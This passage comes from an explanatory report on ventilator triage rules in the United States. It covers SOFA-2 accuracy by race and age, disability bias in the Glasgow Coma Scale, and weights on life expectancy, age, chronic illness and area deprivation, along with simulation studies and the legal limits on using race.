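The developers of SOFA-2, the 2025 revision of the score, did not systematically test it by race, age or sex. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 64,015 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022. Among patients with a recorded race or ethnicity, the AUC ranged from 0.74 for Asian patients to 0.79 for Black patients, and no group's AUC differed significantly from that of white patients.

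Calibration was also fairly even. Ellen and colleagues report it as an intercept, which is zero when predictions are right on average and negative when a score overpredicts deaths. The intercepts for recorded racial and ethnic groups ranged from −0.26 for Hispanic patients to 0.03 for Asian patients. An intercept of −0.26 means the odds of death were about 23% lower than predicted, so a predicted risk of 20% would correspond to a true risk of about 16%. An error of that size would usually leave a patient in the same New York band, but it could decide many cases in a tool that ranks by exact percentages.

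The errors by age were larger. SOFA-2 overpredicted deaths among patients under 45 and underpredicted them among those 75 and older, whose odds of death were almost 50% higher than predicted. At a score of 10, 19.3% of the younger group died, compared with 24.5% of the older group. The new version therefore has the same age problem as the old one and could still disadvantage a racial group whose patients are younger.

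Missing records make the racial results less reassuring. Race or ethnicity was unknown for 14.3% of patients, and 14.1% of those patients died, almost twice the overall rate of 7.2%. An analyst who excludes them leaves out a high-risk group and may wrongly conclude that the score works for everyone. The study also covers only one hospital and treats missing test results as normal, a considerable assumption for the liver grade, where 58% of the data were missing.

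*Does the SOFA-2 score improve mortality prediction compared to SOFA-1* found that 62.7% of intensive care patients from a Boston database scored higher under SOFA-2, although one group of sepsis patients from the same database tended to score lower. If a triage rule kept the same cut-offs, some of the patients who scored higher could fall into a lower-priority band.

### The Glasgow Coma Scale and long-standing disabilities

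SOFA-2 keeps the Glasgow Coma Scale, so it still has the old score's problem with long-standing impairments of speech and movement. The scale gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement.

A woman with cerebral palsy who is fully alert but has never been able to speak or move on command gets 4 points for her eyes, 1 for speech and 4 for pulling away from a pinch. SOFA converts her total of 9 into a brain grade of 3, the second worst. If pneumonia adds five points from other organs, her score is 8 instead of 5, even though the pneumonia has not made her brain any worse. The three extra points raise her forecast risk of death from 20.2% to 33.3% on the table in the Colorado draft, and move her from the first band to the second under New York's rule.

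If staff subtract her usual three points from her score, she returns to the top band. But the brain grade stops at 4. If she later falls into a deep coma, her grade rises from 3 to 4 and her modified score rises by only one point, while a previously healthy patient in the same coma gets four. The correction would then understate her risk. Staff could avoid this by grading the change in her alertness directly, with help from someone who knows how she usually responds.

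The scale is also hard to use on ventilator patients in general, because a breathing tube prevents speech and sedation dulls every response. Ellen and colleagues could not reliably tell whether staff had taken a measurement before or after sedation. When the full coma score was missing, they used the movement part alone. This is a standard fallback, but it would most disadvantage people with paralysis.

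SOFA-2 may create further problems for disabled patients, depending on how programmers implement it. The version that Ellen and colleagues programmed gives patients at least one brain point for taking drugs that treat delirium, including quetiapine and olanzapine. Many people take these drugs for years for schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and software that reads only the medication list could wrongly score them for delirium. It also gives maximum kidney points for dialysis and maximum lung points for advanced breathing support, including BiPAP, which pushes air through a mask. Someone with Patient B's neuromuscular disease may use BiPAP every night at home, and a person with kidney failure may have been on dialysis for a decade. A tool needs data on whether such treatment is new before counting it as a sign of acute illness.

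### Gaps in disability data

None of the studies of SOFA and race measured disability well enough to show how large these errors are. Ellen and colleagues could compare patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, language and insurance because the hospital recorded all five. Repeating their test for disability would require records of how each patient spoke, moved and breathed before the illness, which a list of diagnoses does not provide. Miller and colleagues' data include a history of neurologic disease for 17.8% of patients, but that gives little indication of whether a person could speak or follow commands, since two people with cerebral palsy can have very different coma scores on an ordinary day.

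Researchers also need enough patients. By a standard calculation, they need about 440 in each of two comparison groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the invented example, between a true death rate of 20% and a predicted 28%. A large database easily includes that many Black patients and that many white patients. A single hospital would rarely treat 440 critically ill people who could not speak before they became ill, so several hospitals would have to record usual function in the same way and pool their data.

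## Weights on life expectancy, chronic illness and age

Better measurement can correct a survival score, but people must still decide whether triage should consider anything besides survival. Many triage rules also give weight to the years a patient is expected to have left, to chronic illnesses that may shorten those years, or to age itself. These factors overlap because older people usually have fewer years left and more illnesses, but each factor can rank the same patients differently.

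### Remaining life expectancy

A tool that weighs life expectancy directly needs an estimate of how many years each patient has left. One way to get it is to take the average from a national life table and adjust it for chronic illness. Herington and colleagues did this to count the life-years saved in their Rochester simulation. They used federal tables broken down by age, sex and race, and an illness adjustment that other researchers had calculated for Medicare patients. They applied the adjustment for a 65-year-old to everyone under 65.

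This is good enough for a rough total but a poor way to rank people. At most ages, American life tables show fewer remaining years for Black people than for white people, so a tool that used these tables would lower some patients' priority explicitly because of race. An adjustment based on 65-year-olds is also little better than a guess for Patient B, the 35-year-old with a neuromuscular disease.

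The argument for counting years is that people lose more by dying if they would otherwise have lived longer. If two patients are equally likely to survive, and one would then live 40 years and the other five, choosing the first saves 35 more years of life. The opposing view is that a life saved has the same value however long it lasts. *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (Kuylen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports this view among members of the public and defends it as coherent, because a patient either survives or doesn't, whereas the number of years gained can vary. At the extreme, though, this view would value one extra day of life as much as 40 extra years. Triage rules that ignore life expectancy avoid that result by requiring survival at least to discharge.

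In a second dispute, the philosopher Julian Savulescu and others criticized British guidance as inconsistent for letting doctors consider the chance of survival but not life expectancy. They argued that ranking by survival already disadvantages older people, so it makes little sense to reject life expectancy for doing the same. Kuylen and colleagues replied that age lowers the chance of surviving a particular disease, such as COVID-19, whereas being older almost by definition means being closer to death. In an epidemic that was deadlier for young adults, a weight on survival would favor older patients, but a weight on remaining years would still count against them.

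A weight on remaining years also moves down anyone whose disability shortens life, which is why the federal settlements removed it.

### Quality-adjusted life-years and Oregon's Medicaid plan

In quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, a year lived in poor health counts for less than a year in full health. Health economists ask people to rate different states of health, usually on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death, and multiply each year by the rating. Ten years at 0.7 count as seven QALYs. The common unit lets a health system compare a drug that extends life with an operation that relieves pain. This is a much weaker reason to use QALYs for allocating ventilators, because every patient in the queue needs the same treatment for the same purpose.

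Suppose a tool counts each year of life with Patient B's disability as 0.7 of a year. B's 15 expected years become 10.5, fewer than the 14 years of Patient A, who is 70. When the tool used undiscounted life-years to allocate two ventilators, B got one if the weight b was below about 0.17 or above 0.71. With the discount, B gets one only if b is below about 0.14.

Disability groups object that quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) make saving a disabled person worth less by definition. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, since the disability a person already lives with also lowers their priority for lifesaving treatment. The quality-of-life ratings are also doubtful, since people who live with a disability often rate their own lives higher than people who only imagine the disability would rate them. Better surveys could fix the ratings but would not answer the first objection.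 Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues point out in *Which factors should be included in triage?* (2020) that favoring patients with less disability would produce more QALYs without saving any more lives.

Defenders of QALYs reply that if disability never lowers the value of a year of life, then curing a disability adds no value. But a health system can pay for a cure because the patient wants it, without concluding that the patient's survival mattered less before the cure.

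Oregon's Medicaid plan was the first major test of this dispute under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The state wanted to insure more poor residents by covering fewer services. A commission ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, and legislators planned to fund the first 587. The ranking was based partly on a telephone survey in which about a thousand residents rated life with various symptoms and limitations. In August 1992, HHS refused to approve the plan, reasoning that the survey ratings placed a lower value on disabled people's lives. Oregon dropped the ratings, and HHS approved a revised plan in March 1993.

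Oregon could defend its list on the ground that it ranked treatments, so a disabled person with appendicitis would have had the same coverage as anyone else with appendicitis. A triage tool that uses QALYs lacks that defense because it ranks the patients themselves, and HHS's 2024 rule on value assessment now bars it from discounting patients' years of life because of disability.

### Chronic illness as a substitute for life expectancy

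Most rules meant to save life-years add points for diagnoses, which staff can find quickly in a record, rather than estimating the years. Walsh and colleagues describe several such systems, in which more points mean lower priority. A Maryland framework from 2019 gives one to four points for the SOFA score, one more if the patient is getting worse, and four for a severe chronic illness such as advanced neuromuscular disease. Someone with that disease and a low SOFA score therefore starts with five points, as many as the sickest patient without a chronic illness can get. A 2021 version adds three points for illnesses likely to cause death within a year, which gives the same person the same total as a patient whose SOFA score is above 14.

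These systems count different illnesses. The University of California's rule adds two points for long-term dialysis at any age. The University of Pittsburgh's adds four points for end-stage kidney disease, but only in patients over 75, and the 2019 Maryland framework doesn't list the disease. A 60-year-old on dialysis would lose priority because of it only under the California rule. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* shows how much such details can matter. The study applied two guidelines to the same intensive care patients. One put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest priority group and the other put 8.9%, and the two groups contained largely different people.

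Points for chronic illness can count one condition twice. Suppose pneumonia gives two patients three SOFA points each. The first has healthy kidneys, so the California rule gives that patient one triage point and a place in the highest-priority group. The second has been on dialysis for years and has a creatinine level above 5, which raises the SOFA score to 7. That patient gets two triage points for SOFA and two more for dialysis, and the total of four means a place in the second group. *Operationalizing Ethical Guidance for Ventilator Allocation in Minnesota* warns that counting kidney failure could worsen racial disparities. Minnesota's score identified patients who were very likely to die soon, but they made up only 27% of the patients who died.

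The best argument for these points is that some chronic illnesses lower a patient's chance of surviving the current illness. A hospital can test that on its own records. If a chronic illness does affect survival, the hospital can include it in the survival forecast, weighted by its measured effect, and doesn't need a separate penalty for that purpose.

### Age bands, tie-breakers and fair innings

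A triage rule can use age as the main basis for ranking patients, as points within a score, or as a tie-breaker. Pittsburgh's rule breaks ties by age group: under 40, 40 to 60, 61 to 75, and over 75. A 60-year-old therefore has priority over a 61-year-old but ties with a 40-year-old. Maryland's 2019 framework set each cut-off ten years higher, and the 2021 version dropped the age groups.

A tie-breaker matters more when the main ranking has few levels. Saskatchewan's rule, as Walsh and colleagues simulated it, sorts most patients into two SOFA bands, divided between scores of 7 and 8. About three-quarters of random pairs of patients in the Rochester data would tie on that measure. The rule then favors pregnant patients, followed by health workers, and would break most of the remaining ties in favor of the younger age group.

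Some supporters of age criteria use age only to predict survival. Others rely on the "fair innings" argument that young people should have priority so that they too can reach the later stages of life. A related argument is that young and middle-aged adults should have priority so that they can finish projects such as raising children. Neither argument depends on how long the patient will live afterward. In the example, B, aged 35, ranks first under fair innings, followed by C, aged 40, and A, aged 70. B did not rank first under any weight on life expectancy, so a hospital that treats fair innings and life-years as the same aim could give its only ventilator to a patient who is the wrong choice by its own standard.

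Fair innings can be defended well against the charge that it resembles racial discrimination, because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens*, therefore see no injustice to older people, who have already had the opportunities that the rule protects. But someone who was already 70 when a state adopted the rule never had its protection. Age is also a crude measure of what a person has had from life, since a 70-year-old who spent decades in poverty or illness may have had less than a healthy 50-year-old. Fair innings is the hardest use of age to defend under the Age Discrimination Act because it uses age for its own sake.

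### The Rochester simulation

Herington and colleagues tested the effects of these weights using data from 3,707 admissions to three hospitals between April 2020 and May 2021. About a third of the patients had COVID-19, the average age was 62, and 72.6% survived to leave the hospital. For the main test, the researchers put patients in random pairs with one ventilator per pair and assigned it to whoever ranked higher. They assumed that this patient would have the same outcome as in real life and that the other would die. They repeated this 1,000 times for each rule.

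The table shows lives and life-years saved per 1,000 patients beyond what a lottery would save, and the share of each group that got a ventilator.

| Rule | Extra lives | Extra life-years | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year age bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 59.8% | 64.8% | 46.6% |
| Colorado (SOFA, illness and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 | 56.5% | About 61% | 47.8% |
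| Exact SOFA score | 16.6 | 842 | 51.8% | 55.2% | 49.7% |
| New York (three SOFA bands) | 13.1 | 409 | 50.4% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Maryland 2021 (SOFA and illness) | 8.5 | 423 | 50.8% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

These figures are from the peer-reviewed version, which *PLOS ONE* published in September 2024. A preprint from March 2024 had almost the same results for age bands (28.7 lives and 3,408 life-years) and for New York's rule (13.2 lives and 416 life-years).

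The differences between the rules are modest. A lottery would leave 363 survivors per 1,000 patients, and age bands would leave 392. At these survival rates, someone who knew in advance which patients would live could save about 462, so age bands would achieve less than a third of the possible gain over a lottery. The choice of rule matters less in a mild shortage. With nine ventilators for ten patients, age bands would save about three more lives per 1,000 than New York's rule, so such a hospital would save nearly as many lives without considering age.

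Age worked well as a triage criterion because it strongly predicted death. In Herington and colleagues' statistical model, ten more years of age lowered the odds of survival about as much as 3.3 more SOFA points. Age also largely determines life expectancy, so the rules that saved more lives generally saved more life-years too. The researchers found no trade-off between the two aims.

That finding applies only to the rules tested, none of which ranked patients by the best available forecast of survival. A model that combined exact age with the exact SOFA score would probably save more lives than age bands. Adding a weight on remaining years to that model could reduce the number of lives saved, as in the invented example, where it moves the ventilator from A, who has a 0.80 chance of survival, to C, who has a 0.65 chance.

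Chronic illness was a much weaker guide. Maryland's rule saved fewer lives than New York's although it used more information. The two rules also draw their SOFA bands differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the illness points. But in the statistical model, patients with higher scores on the illness index had slightly better odds of survival after adjustment for age and SOFA. One possible reason is that patients who live longer in the hospital collect more diagnosis codes. A rule that gives patients with high index scores lower priority would do badly on such data. Colorado's rule did well, but perhaps mainly because its illness index includes age. In the preprint, Herington and colleagues credited the rule with only 14.7 extra lives, apparently because they had left age out of the index.

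Black and Hispanic patients got more ventilators under age bands because they were younger. Black patients averaged 56 years old and Hispanic patients 53, compared with 64 for white patients. Age adjustment removes this advantage by estimating what each group's survival would have been if all groups had the same mix of ages. Under age bands, adjusted survival was 68.2% for Black patients, 71.1% for white patients and 73.7% for Hispanic patients. These rates can exceed 50% because the standard mix of ages is much younger than the hospitals' patients. The rule therefore gave a Black patient no advantage over a white patient of the same age.

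The age bands did not create the gap in adjusted survival, since the three groups ranked in the same order under a lottery and when everyone got a ventilator. The gap may be due to chance. With no shortage, the margin of error for Black patients' survival rate ran from 74.5% to 87.4%. The simulated rates have far smaller margins, but these measure only how much the results change when a computer pairs the same patients differently.

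Apart from the lottery, New York's rule treated the racial groups most evenly, but it saved only 16 extra lives per 1,000 Black patients, compared with 102 under age bands. For white patients, it saved 13.5 extra lives per 1,000, compared with 4.4 under age bands. Herington and colleagues call choosing New York's rule for the sake of racial equality "levelling down," because it would save far fewer Black and Hispanic patients and only slightly more white patients. However, age bands achieve their gains by giving older patients of every race lower priority. An 80-year-old Black patient would move to the back of the queue, and averages by race would not show this.

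Colorado's rule creates the same conflict over disability. It gives lower priority to people with dementia, heart failure or paralysis on one side of the body, but an auditor who checked only race would see just that it gave ventilators to more than half of Black and Hispanic patients. The study has no results by disability, so it can't show how many disabled patients would have died because of their lower priority.

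Several assumptions limit what the simulation can predict. It counts every patient denied a ventilator as a death, but some would survive, especially the less sick, so it probably exaggerates the benefit of giving less sick patients priority. No patient in the model loses a ventilator after reassessment, although the rules in New York, Maryland and Colorado provide for it. The model also ignores how long each patient needs the ventilator. Walsh and colleagues criticize this type of simulation for drawing small groups from a much larger set of patients and treating each group as if its members had all arrived at once.

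### Why the results differed in Chicago

*Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to 998 patients in the Chicago area. Choosing the youngest first again saved the most lives, with 34.7% of patients surviving. Survival was 33.5% under a combined rule that used SOFA bands, added three points for severe chronic illness and broke ties by age group. It was 32.9% with SOFA bands alone and 31.1% with a lottery.

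The results by race were quite different from Rochester's. Under both the SOFA bands and the combined rule, 29% of Black patients survived, compared with averages of 33% and 34%. Under youngest-first, Black patients survived at about the average rate and Hispanic patients at a higher rate.

Differences between the patients are a better explanation for this than differences between the rules. In their preprint, Herington and colleagues tested a version of the combined rule with a different threshold for severe illness, and in Rochester it gave ventilators to 53.3% of Black patients and 49.1% of white patients. In Chicago, Black patients had an average SOFA score of 9.2, compared with 7.5 for white patients, and were more than twice as likely to have a severe chronic illness. In Rochester, Black patients had slightly lower SOFA scores than white patients. The age gap between Black and white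 patients was also smaller in Chicago, at about five years instead of eight, so the age tie-breaker could do less to offset the other differences.

Bhavani and colleagues studied only patients with COVID-19, but that is probably not the main reason the two studies' results differ. When Herington and colleagues varied the share of COVID-19 patients in their simulation, only the exact SOFA rule gave significantly different results. They suggest that socially disadvantaged Black and Hispanic patients may have been more likely to go to the Rochester area's other large hospital system. The teams also measured SOFA at different times. The Rochester team used the score from the 24 hours before the patient went on a ventilator, and the Chicago team used the highest score in the first 24 hours of intensive care.

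Black patients in Chicago had higher SOFA scores than others but survived about as often when a lottery gave everyone the same chance. This fits the evidence that SOFA overstates Black patients' risk, though their younger age may also have helped them survive.

In Chicago, the oldest patients bore the heaviest burden that any rule imposed. Under youngest-first, 76% of patients under 40 survived, compared with 2.6% of those 80 or older. Under a lottery, the rates were 40% and 24%. Under the combined rule, they were 53% and 19%, even though the age tie-breaker decided only 15% of the pairs. An audit of race alone would have approved youngest-first in both cities, although the rule shut out almost everyone over 80.

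### What the public prefers

Public opinion doesn't clearly show how hospitals should set these weights, partly because people's answers depend on how researchers ask the question. Wilkinson and colleagues surveyed 763 British adults in mid-2020, asking them to choose between two patients or toss a coin. Unless the difference in life expectancy was very small, 78% to 83% chose the patient with more years left. Between 71% and 79% chose the younger patient even when told that both had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy. Something like the fair innings argument most likely explains this preference. In another survey, *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, respondents gave more ventilators to people under 40 and fewer to those 60 or older.

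A few weeks after the British survey, Kuylen and colleagues held four two-hour online workshops with 22 Londoners. The participants firmly rejected fair innings as arbitrary, pointing out that some people develop late and that many start their own projects in retirement. They wanted to save the most lives and doubted that doctors could predict life expectancy. They also disliked lotteries.

The two results may be compatible. Survey respondents had exact facts about two strangers, whereas workshop participants considered what principle doctors should follow when forecasts are uncertain. Someone could choose the younger stranger and still oppose a written policy that disfavors older people. The workshops also included many older people by design.

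Age was more acceptable as a tie-breaker. For *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care*, Calderon Ramirez and colleagues held discussions with 47 people in Quebec and Ontario in 2022. Most preferred to break ties in favor of patients who had lived through fewer stages of life. Participants generally saw a lottery as a last resort, although a few came to see it as the fairest method. Participants also supported putting survival first.

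American groups have reached different conclusions about life expectancy. *Ethical dilemmas due to the Covid-19 pandemic* describes a panel of 228 people who favored saving the most lives and the most life-years over first-come, first-served. A 2009 project in Minnesota, which Wilkinson and colleagues summarize, opposed rationing ventilators by life expectancy or quality of life. In *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020) found that 30 residents of Central Texas cared most about consistent rules. The residents also often raised patients' obligations to their families, which weights on age or illness do not measure.

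A weight can be unlawful even if most people support it. In the British survey, 74% chose a patient without a disability over one with a profound learning disability, but an American hospital could not legally act on that preference. Opinion was much more divided in the three other comparisons involving disability, where about as many people chose to toss a coin as chose the less disabled patient.

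Respondents were also reluctant to choose between patients based on small differences. When one patient had 15 years left and the other had 14, 55% chose to toss a coin, and 65% did so when the patients were aged 71 and 72. The priority formula counts even small differences, so at a high enough b, Patient B's single extra year outweighs Patient A's better chance of survival. A hospital that shared the respondents' view would have to program the formula to ignore extra years below a set minimum.

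## Adjustments for social disadvantage and race

The weights on survival, life expectancy and age do not account for why one patient arrives sicker than another. Some doctors and ethicists think triage rules should, because poverty and discrimination damage people's health, and ranking by prognosis then also lowers those people's priority for care. Their proposals include extra points for patients from deprived neighborhoods, lotteries that give those patients better odds, a reserved share of the ventilators, and priority based directly on race.

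### Points for living in a deprived area

Douglas White and Bernard Lo, who wrote the guidance that New Jersey adopted, proposed using the Area Deprivation Index (ADI). The index ranks small census areas by measures such as income, education and housing, often from 1 (least deprived) to 10 (most). The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Critical Care in Public Health Emergency* (2021) lists saving lives and equitable access as its two main goals. The Pittsburgh rule that Walsh and colleagues programmed subtracts one point from the scores of patients from areas ranked 8 or higher, which raises their priority. It also subtracts a point for essential workers, such as bus drivers and grocery workers.

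That one point can offset a small or large difference in the risk of death, depending on where the patients fall in the SOFA bands. The rule gives one point for a SOFA score below 6, two for 6 to 8, three for 9 to 11 and four above 11. With the adjustment, a patient from a deprived area with a SOFA score of 8 ties with a patient from elsewhere who has a 5. On the Colorado draft's table, their risks of death are 33.3% and 20.2%. But a patient from a deprived area with a 12, whose risk is 95.2%, ties with a patient from elsewhere with a 9, whose risk is 33.3%.

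An AI tool could keep the trade-off constant by adding a fixed amount, c, to the predicted survival of anyone from a deprived area. In the earlier example, A had a 0.80 chance of survival, B had 0.75 and C had 0.65. If only B lives in a deprived area, B ranks above A once c exceeds 0.05. C would rank above A only if c exceeded 0.15, assuming only C lived in a deprived area, and choosing C over A would save 0.15 fewer lives on average. A hospital that sets c can at least see how much expected survival it is giving up.

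The best test of the one-point adjustment on real patients found a small effect. Ross-Driscoll, Esper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Approaches to Improve Equity in Critical Care Resource Allocation*, scored 3,246 Black and white intensive care patients at four Atlanta hospitals. At a moderate level of scarcity, the adjustment moved 49 Black patients (about 2.8%) and 16 white patients (about 1.1%) into the higher-priority group. Removing the points for a high risk of death within five years moved many more patients (236 Black and 197 white), but nearly equal proportions of each group.

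Neither change significantly altered the racial distribution of scores. There was little difference to correct, since Black patients were already slightly more likely than white patients to be in the higher-priority group at that cut-off. A hospital in a city like Chicago, where Black patients had much higher SOFA scores, might get a different result. The Atlanta team also lacked doctors' judgments of long-term prognosis for 36.6% of patients, and it counted changes in priority, not deaths.

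In *Social Factors and Critical Care Triage*, Hick and Hanfling (2021) opposed giving individuals points for their address. They supported using the index to decide where to send vaccines, tests and early treatment, because these benefit a whole neighborhood. A ventilator goes to one person, who might be well off and live a few blocks from someone much poorer and sicker. In a reply printed with the letter, White and Lo pointed out that survival scores also misclassify people. If a hospital denies treatment to 100 patients who each have a 75% risk of death even with treatment, 25 of those who die would have lived if treated.

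This reply shows that a few misclassified patients are not enough reason to reject the index. But a hospital can check a survival score against later deaths, and it has no comparable way to check whether a patient was disadvantaged. So the index needs to be accurate before anyone uses it, and in some cities it isn't. *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index* cites research that found only a very weak relationship between ADI scores and life expectancy in New York, Washington and San Francisco. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* warns that the ADI can overlook deprived urban areas where housing is expensive. Walsh and colleagues have yet to publish their results from New York City, where a weak effect could reflect the index as much as the policy. They plan a separate analysis with another measure, the Social Vulnerability Index.

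### Weighted lotteries

In a weighted lottery, every patient has some chance of treatment, but disadvantaged patients have better odds. The Pittsburgh health system UPMC used one to allocate the COVID-19 drug remdesivir, and Pennsylvania later endorsed the method, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2024).

Oregon has gone furthest toward using one in intensive care. In 2021 the state suggested using the ADI to offset triage rules that disadvantage people with underlying illnesses. OPB (2021) reported that hospital systems asked for practical guidance that August and got no reply. An advisory committee met from May 2022 to June 2023 but did not agree on recommendations, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Crisis Care Guidance*. The state's final 2024 guidance nevertheless includes an "equitable chances tiebreaker," which weights a random draw by ADI when patients have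 the same prognosis for survival to discharge.

The Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Summary* reports that members of the public asked how a hospital would get the data during an emergency and how the draw would treat homeless patients. Others wanted the state to run the calculations centrally. The Authority also replaced state rankings with national percentiles because Oregon hospitals would be treating patients from other states. This affects who benefits, because a state ranking always puts about 30% of a state's areas in its top three tenths, while a national ranking could put a far smaller share there in a state with expensive housing.

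Doubling a patient's tickets doesn't always double their chance of treatment, so the weights are easy to misread. Suppose three patients tie, and one from a deprived area has two tickets while the others have one each. With one ventilator, that patient has a 50% chance and each of the others has 25%. With two ventilators, the chances are 83% and 58%. An audit should therefore report each group's chance of treatment at several levels of scarcity, as well as the number of tickets.

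Most patients tie under New York's wide bands, so a weighted draw would influence most decisions. It would also lead to some additional deaths, because patients in the same band can have quite different chances of survival.

### Reserved shares of the supply

*Leaving No Ethical Value Behind* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) proposed dividing the supply into categories, each with its own ranking of patients. A hospital could allocate most ventilators by predicted survival and reserve some for patients from deprived areas or for health workers. The economists present this as a compromise between people who disagree about priorities, since no single ranking has to cover every ventilator. According to Sönmez, Massachusetts considered the idea for ventilators but did not adopt it.

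The order in which a hospital fills the categories can matter as much as their size. In this invented example, a hospital has four ventilators, reserves two for patients from deprived areas, and ranks patients within each category by their chance of survival.

| Patient | Deprived area? | Chance of survival | Reserved places filled first | Open places filled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | 0.90 | Reserved | Open |
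| Q | No | 0.85 | Open | Open |
| R | Yes | 0.80 | Reserved | Reserved |
| S | No | 0.75 | Open | No ventilator |
| T | Yes | 0.65 | No ventilator | Reserved |
| U | No | 0.60 | No ventilator | No ventilator |

If the hospital fills the reserved places first, P and R take them, and Q and S take the open ones. The same four people would have been treated with no reserve. If it fills the open places first, P and Q take them, which leaves the reserved places for R and T. T then gets a ventilator instead of S, and the expected number of survivors falls from 3.3 to 3.2. In both cases, the hospital could truthfully announce that it had reserved half its ventilators for deprived areas.

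The same thing happens when a lottery fills each category. Suppose 100 patients need a drug, 40 of them live in deprived areas, and the hospital has 50 courses, 10 of them reserved for those 40 patients. Drawing the reserved courses first gives patients from deprived areas a 58% chance of treatment and everyone else 44%. Drawing the open courses first gives patients from deprived areas 65% and everyone else 40%. A reserve can therefore have the same effect as a weighted lottery, and Sönmez describes UPMC's lottery as a special case of a reserve system.

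Ventilators are harder than drugs to divide into reserve categories because they become free one at a time. The software has to assign each ventilator to a category, and it needs a rule for when no eligible patient is waiting for a reserved one. Releasing it to the next patient in the open queue saves lives that would be lost if it sat unused. An auditor should treat the size of the reserve, the filling order and the release rule as separate value judgments.

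### The antiviral rules of New York, Utah and Minnesota

The main American test of race as an explicit criterion came in the winter of 2021–22, when the Omicron variant was spreading and antiviral pills and antibody infusions for people newly infected with COVID-19 were scarce. That December, New York's health department told clinicians to count being nonwhite or Hispanic as a risk factor for severe illness. A patient with no listed medical condition could qualify for the pills on that basis. Utah and Minnesota used point scores that added two points for race or ethnicity. Minnesota gave the same number of points for being 65 or older, so a healthy Black 20-year-old could outrank a healthy white 64-year-old.

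Officials defended race as a predictor of need. In *Affirmative action in healthcare resource allocation*, Zohny, Davies and Wilkinson (2022) make a similar argument for vaccines, which they call risk equivalence. If people aged 55 to 60 from a disadvantaged racial group have the same risk of serious illness as people aged 60 to 65 from the majority, both groups should have the same priority. This argument is weaker for antivirals because racial gaps in COVID-19 deaths across a population partly reflect who gets infected. Antivirals go to people who are already infected, so only the difference in risk after infection is relevant, and a score can capture much of that through age and existing illness.

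Minnesota and Utah removed race from their scores in January 2022 after opponents threatened to sue. Utah said it would try to place the drugs where communities of color could easily get them. New York kept its guidance and faced lawsuits. In *Roberts v. Bassett*, a federal judge in Brooklyn dismissed a challenge by two men because they had not shown that the guidance was likely to deny them treatment. The appeals court agreed in November 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, by then called *Roberts v. McDonald*, in 2023. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, wrote that any future use of racial classifications to ration treatment would be a strong candidate for prompt review. No court in the case decided whether New York's criterion was lawful.

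The medical argument for these antiviral rules does not apply to ventilators. A high risk of death is a reason to give someone an antiviral early, but under most triage rules it lowers a patient's priority for a ventilator. A ventilator tool that used race as a risk factor could therefore lower the priority of the people the antiviral rules were meant to help. Racial priority for ventilators would need a separate argument based on justice.

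### The argument over color-blind triage

In *Rationing, racism and justice*, Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya (2021) argued that the use of creatinine and life expectancy in New Jersey's policy added to disadvantages many Black patients already faced, even though the policy did not mention race. In their view, keeping such a rule is a choice that needs justification, even if officials call the rule objective. Their options include more diverse decision-making, several changes to the use of creatinine, extra weight for equity, and abandoning the standard model. Whichever option a state chooses, they want it to monitor and report unequal effects.

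Mills's *Racial Bias in Ventilator Triage Guidelines* quotes figures showing that ranking by SOFA alone gave ventilators to 44% of Black patients and 54% of white patients. These figures appear to come from the Chicago simulation, because the average SOFA scores are identical. The Rochester results showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. This variation supports the demand for monitoring more than it supports any fixed adjustment.

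The case for adjustment is strongest for correcting creatinine, which can save lives as well as make the ranking fairer. Extra weight for equity is harder to defend because it would apply even when the score is right. White, Lo and Peek argue in *Is considering social determinants of health ethically permissible for fair allocation* that ranking by prognosis alone would worsen existing health disparities. White and Lo have also said that they aim only to address the effects of present-day unfairness during a pandemic, and that compensation for slavery or segregation would need much larger policies.

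Zohny and colleagues identify a serious ethical objection to racial priority. People who lose a place in education or employment through affirmative action usually find another one, but patients who lose a ventilator usually die. If the patients who gain priority are less likely to survive or need longer treatment, more people will die overall, including some from the disadvantaged groups. Zohny and colleagues do not conclude that efficiency should always take precedence, since a rule that entirely ignored disadvantaged patients who are harder to save would also be wrong.

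Race is also a rough measure of the disadvantage that supporters want to offset. A wealthy Black surgeon would gain priority over a white patient who had been poor all her life. Supporters can reply that discrimination harms wealthy Black people too, including in medical care. That is a good reason to check doctors' assessments for bias, but it doesn't show how large a bonus a particular patient should get.

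There is less disagreement about what Zohny and colleagues call weak affirmative action, which they find compelling. For ventilators, it means keeping bias out of assessments and making sure that hospitals serving disadvantaged groups have as many machines and trained staff as other hospitals. It resembles the neighborhood-level help that Hick and Hanfling favor, and it can help patients before anyone has to rank them.

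### What hospitals can still use

Giving patients priority directly by race was legally doubtful even before HHS removed the Title VI provision on special consideration of race in July 2026. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions and applied the same strict test to private universities that take federal money. Under that test, a hospital would have to prove that it had a compelling reason to use race and could not achieve its aim another way. In *Vitolo v. Guzman* (2021), a federal appeals court had already stopped the government from using race to decide which applications for pandemic restaurant aid to process first.

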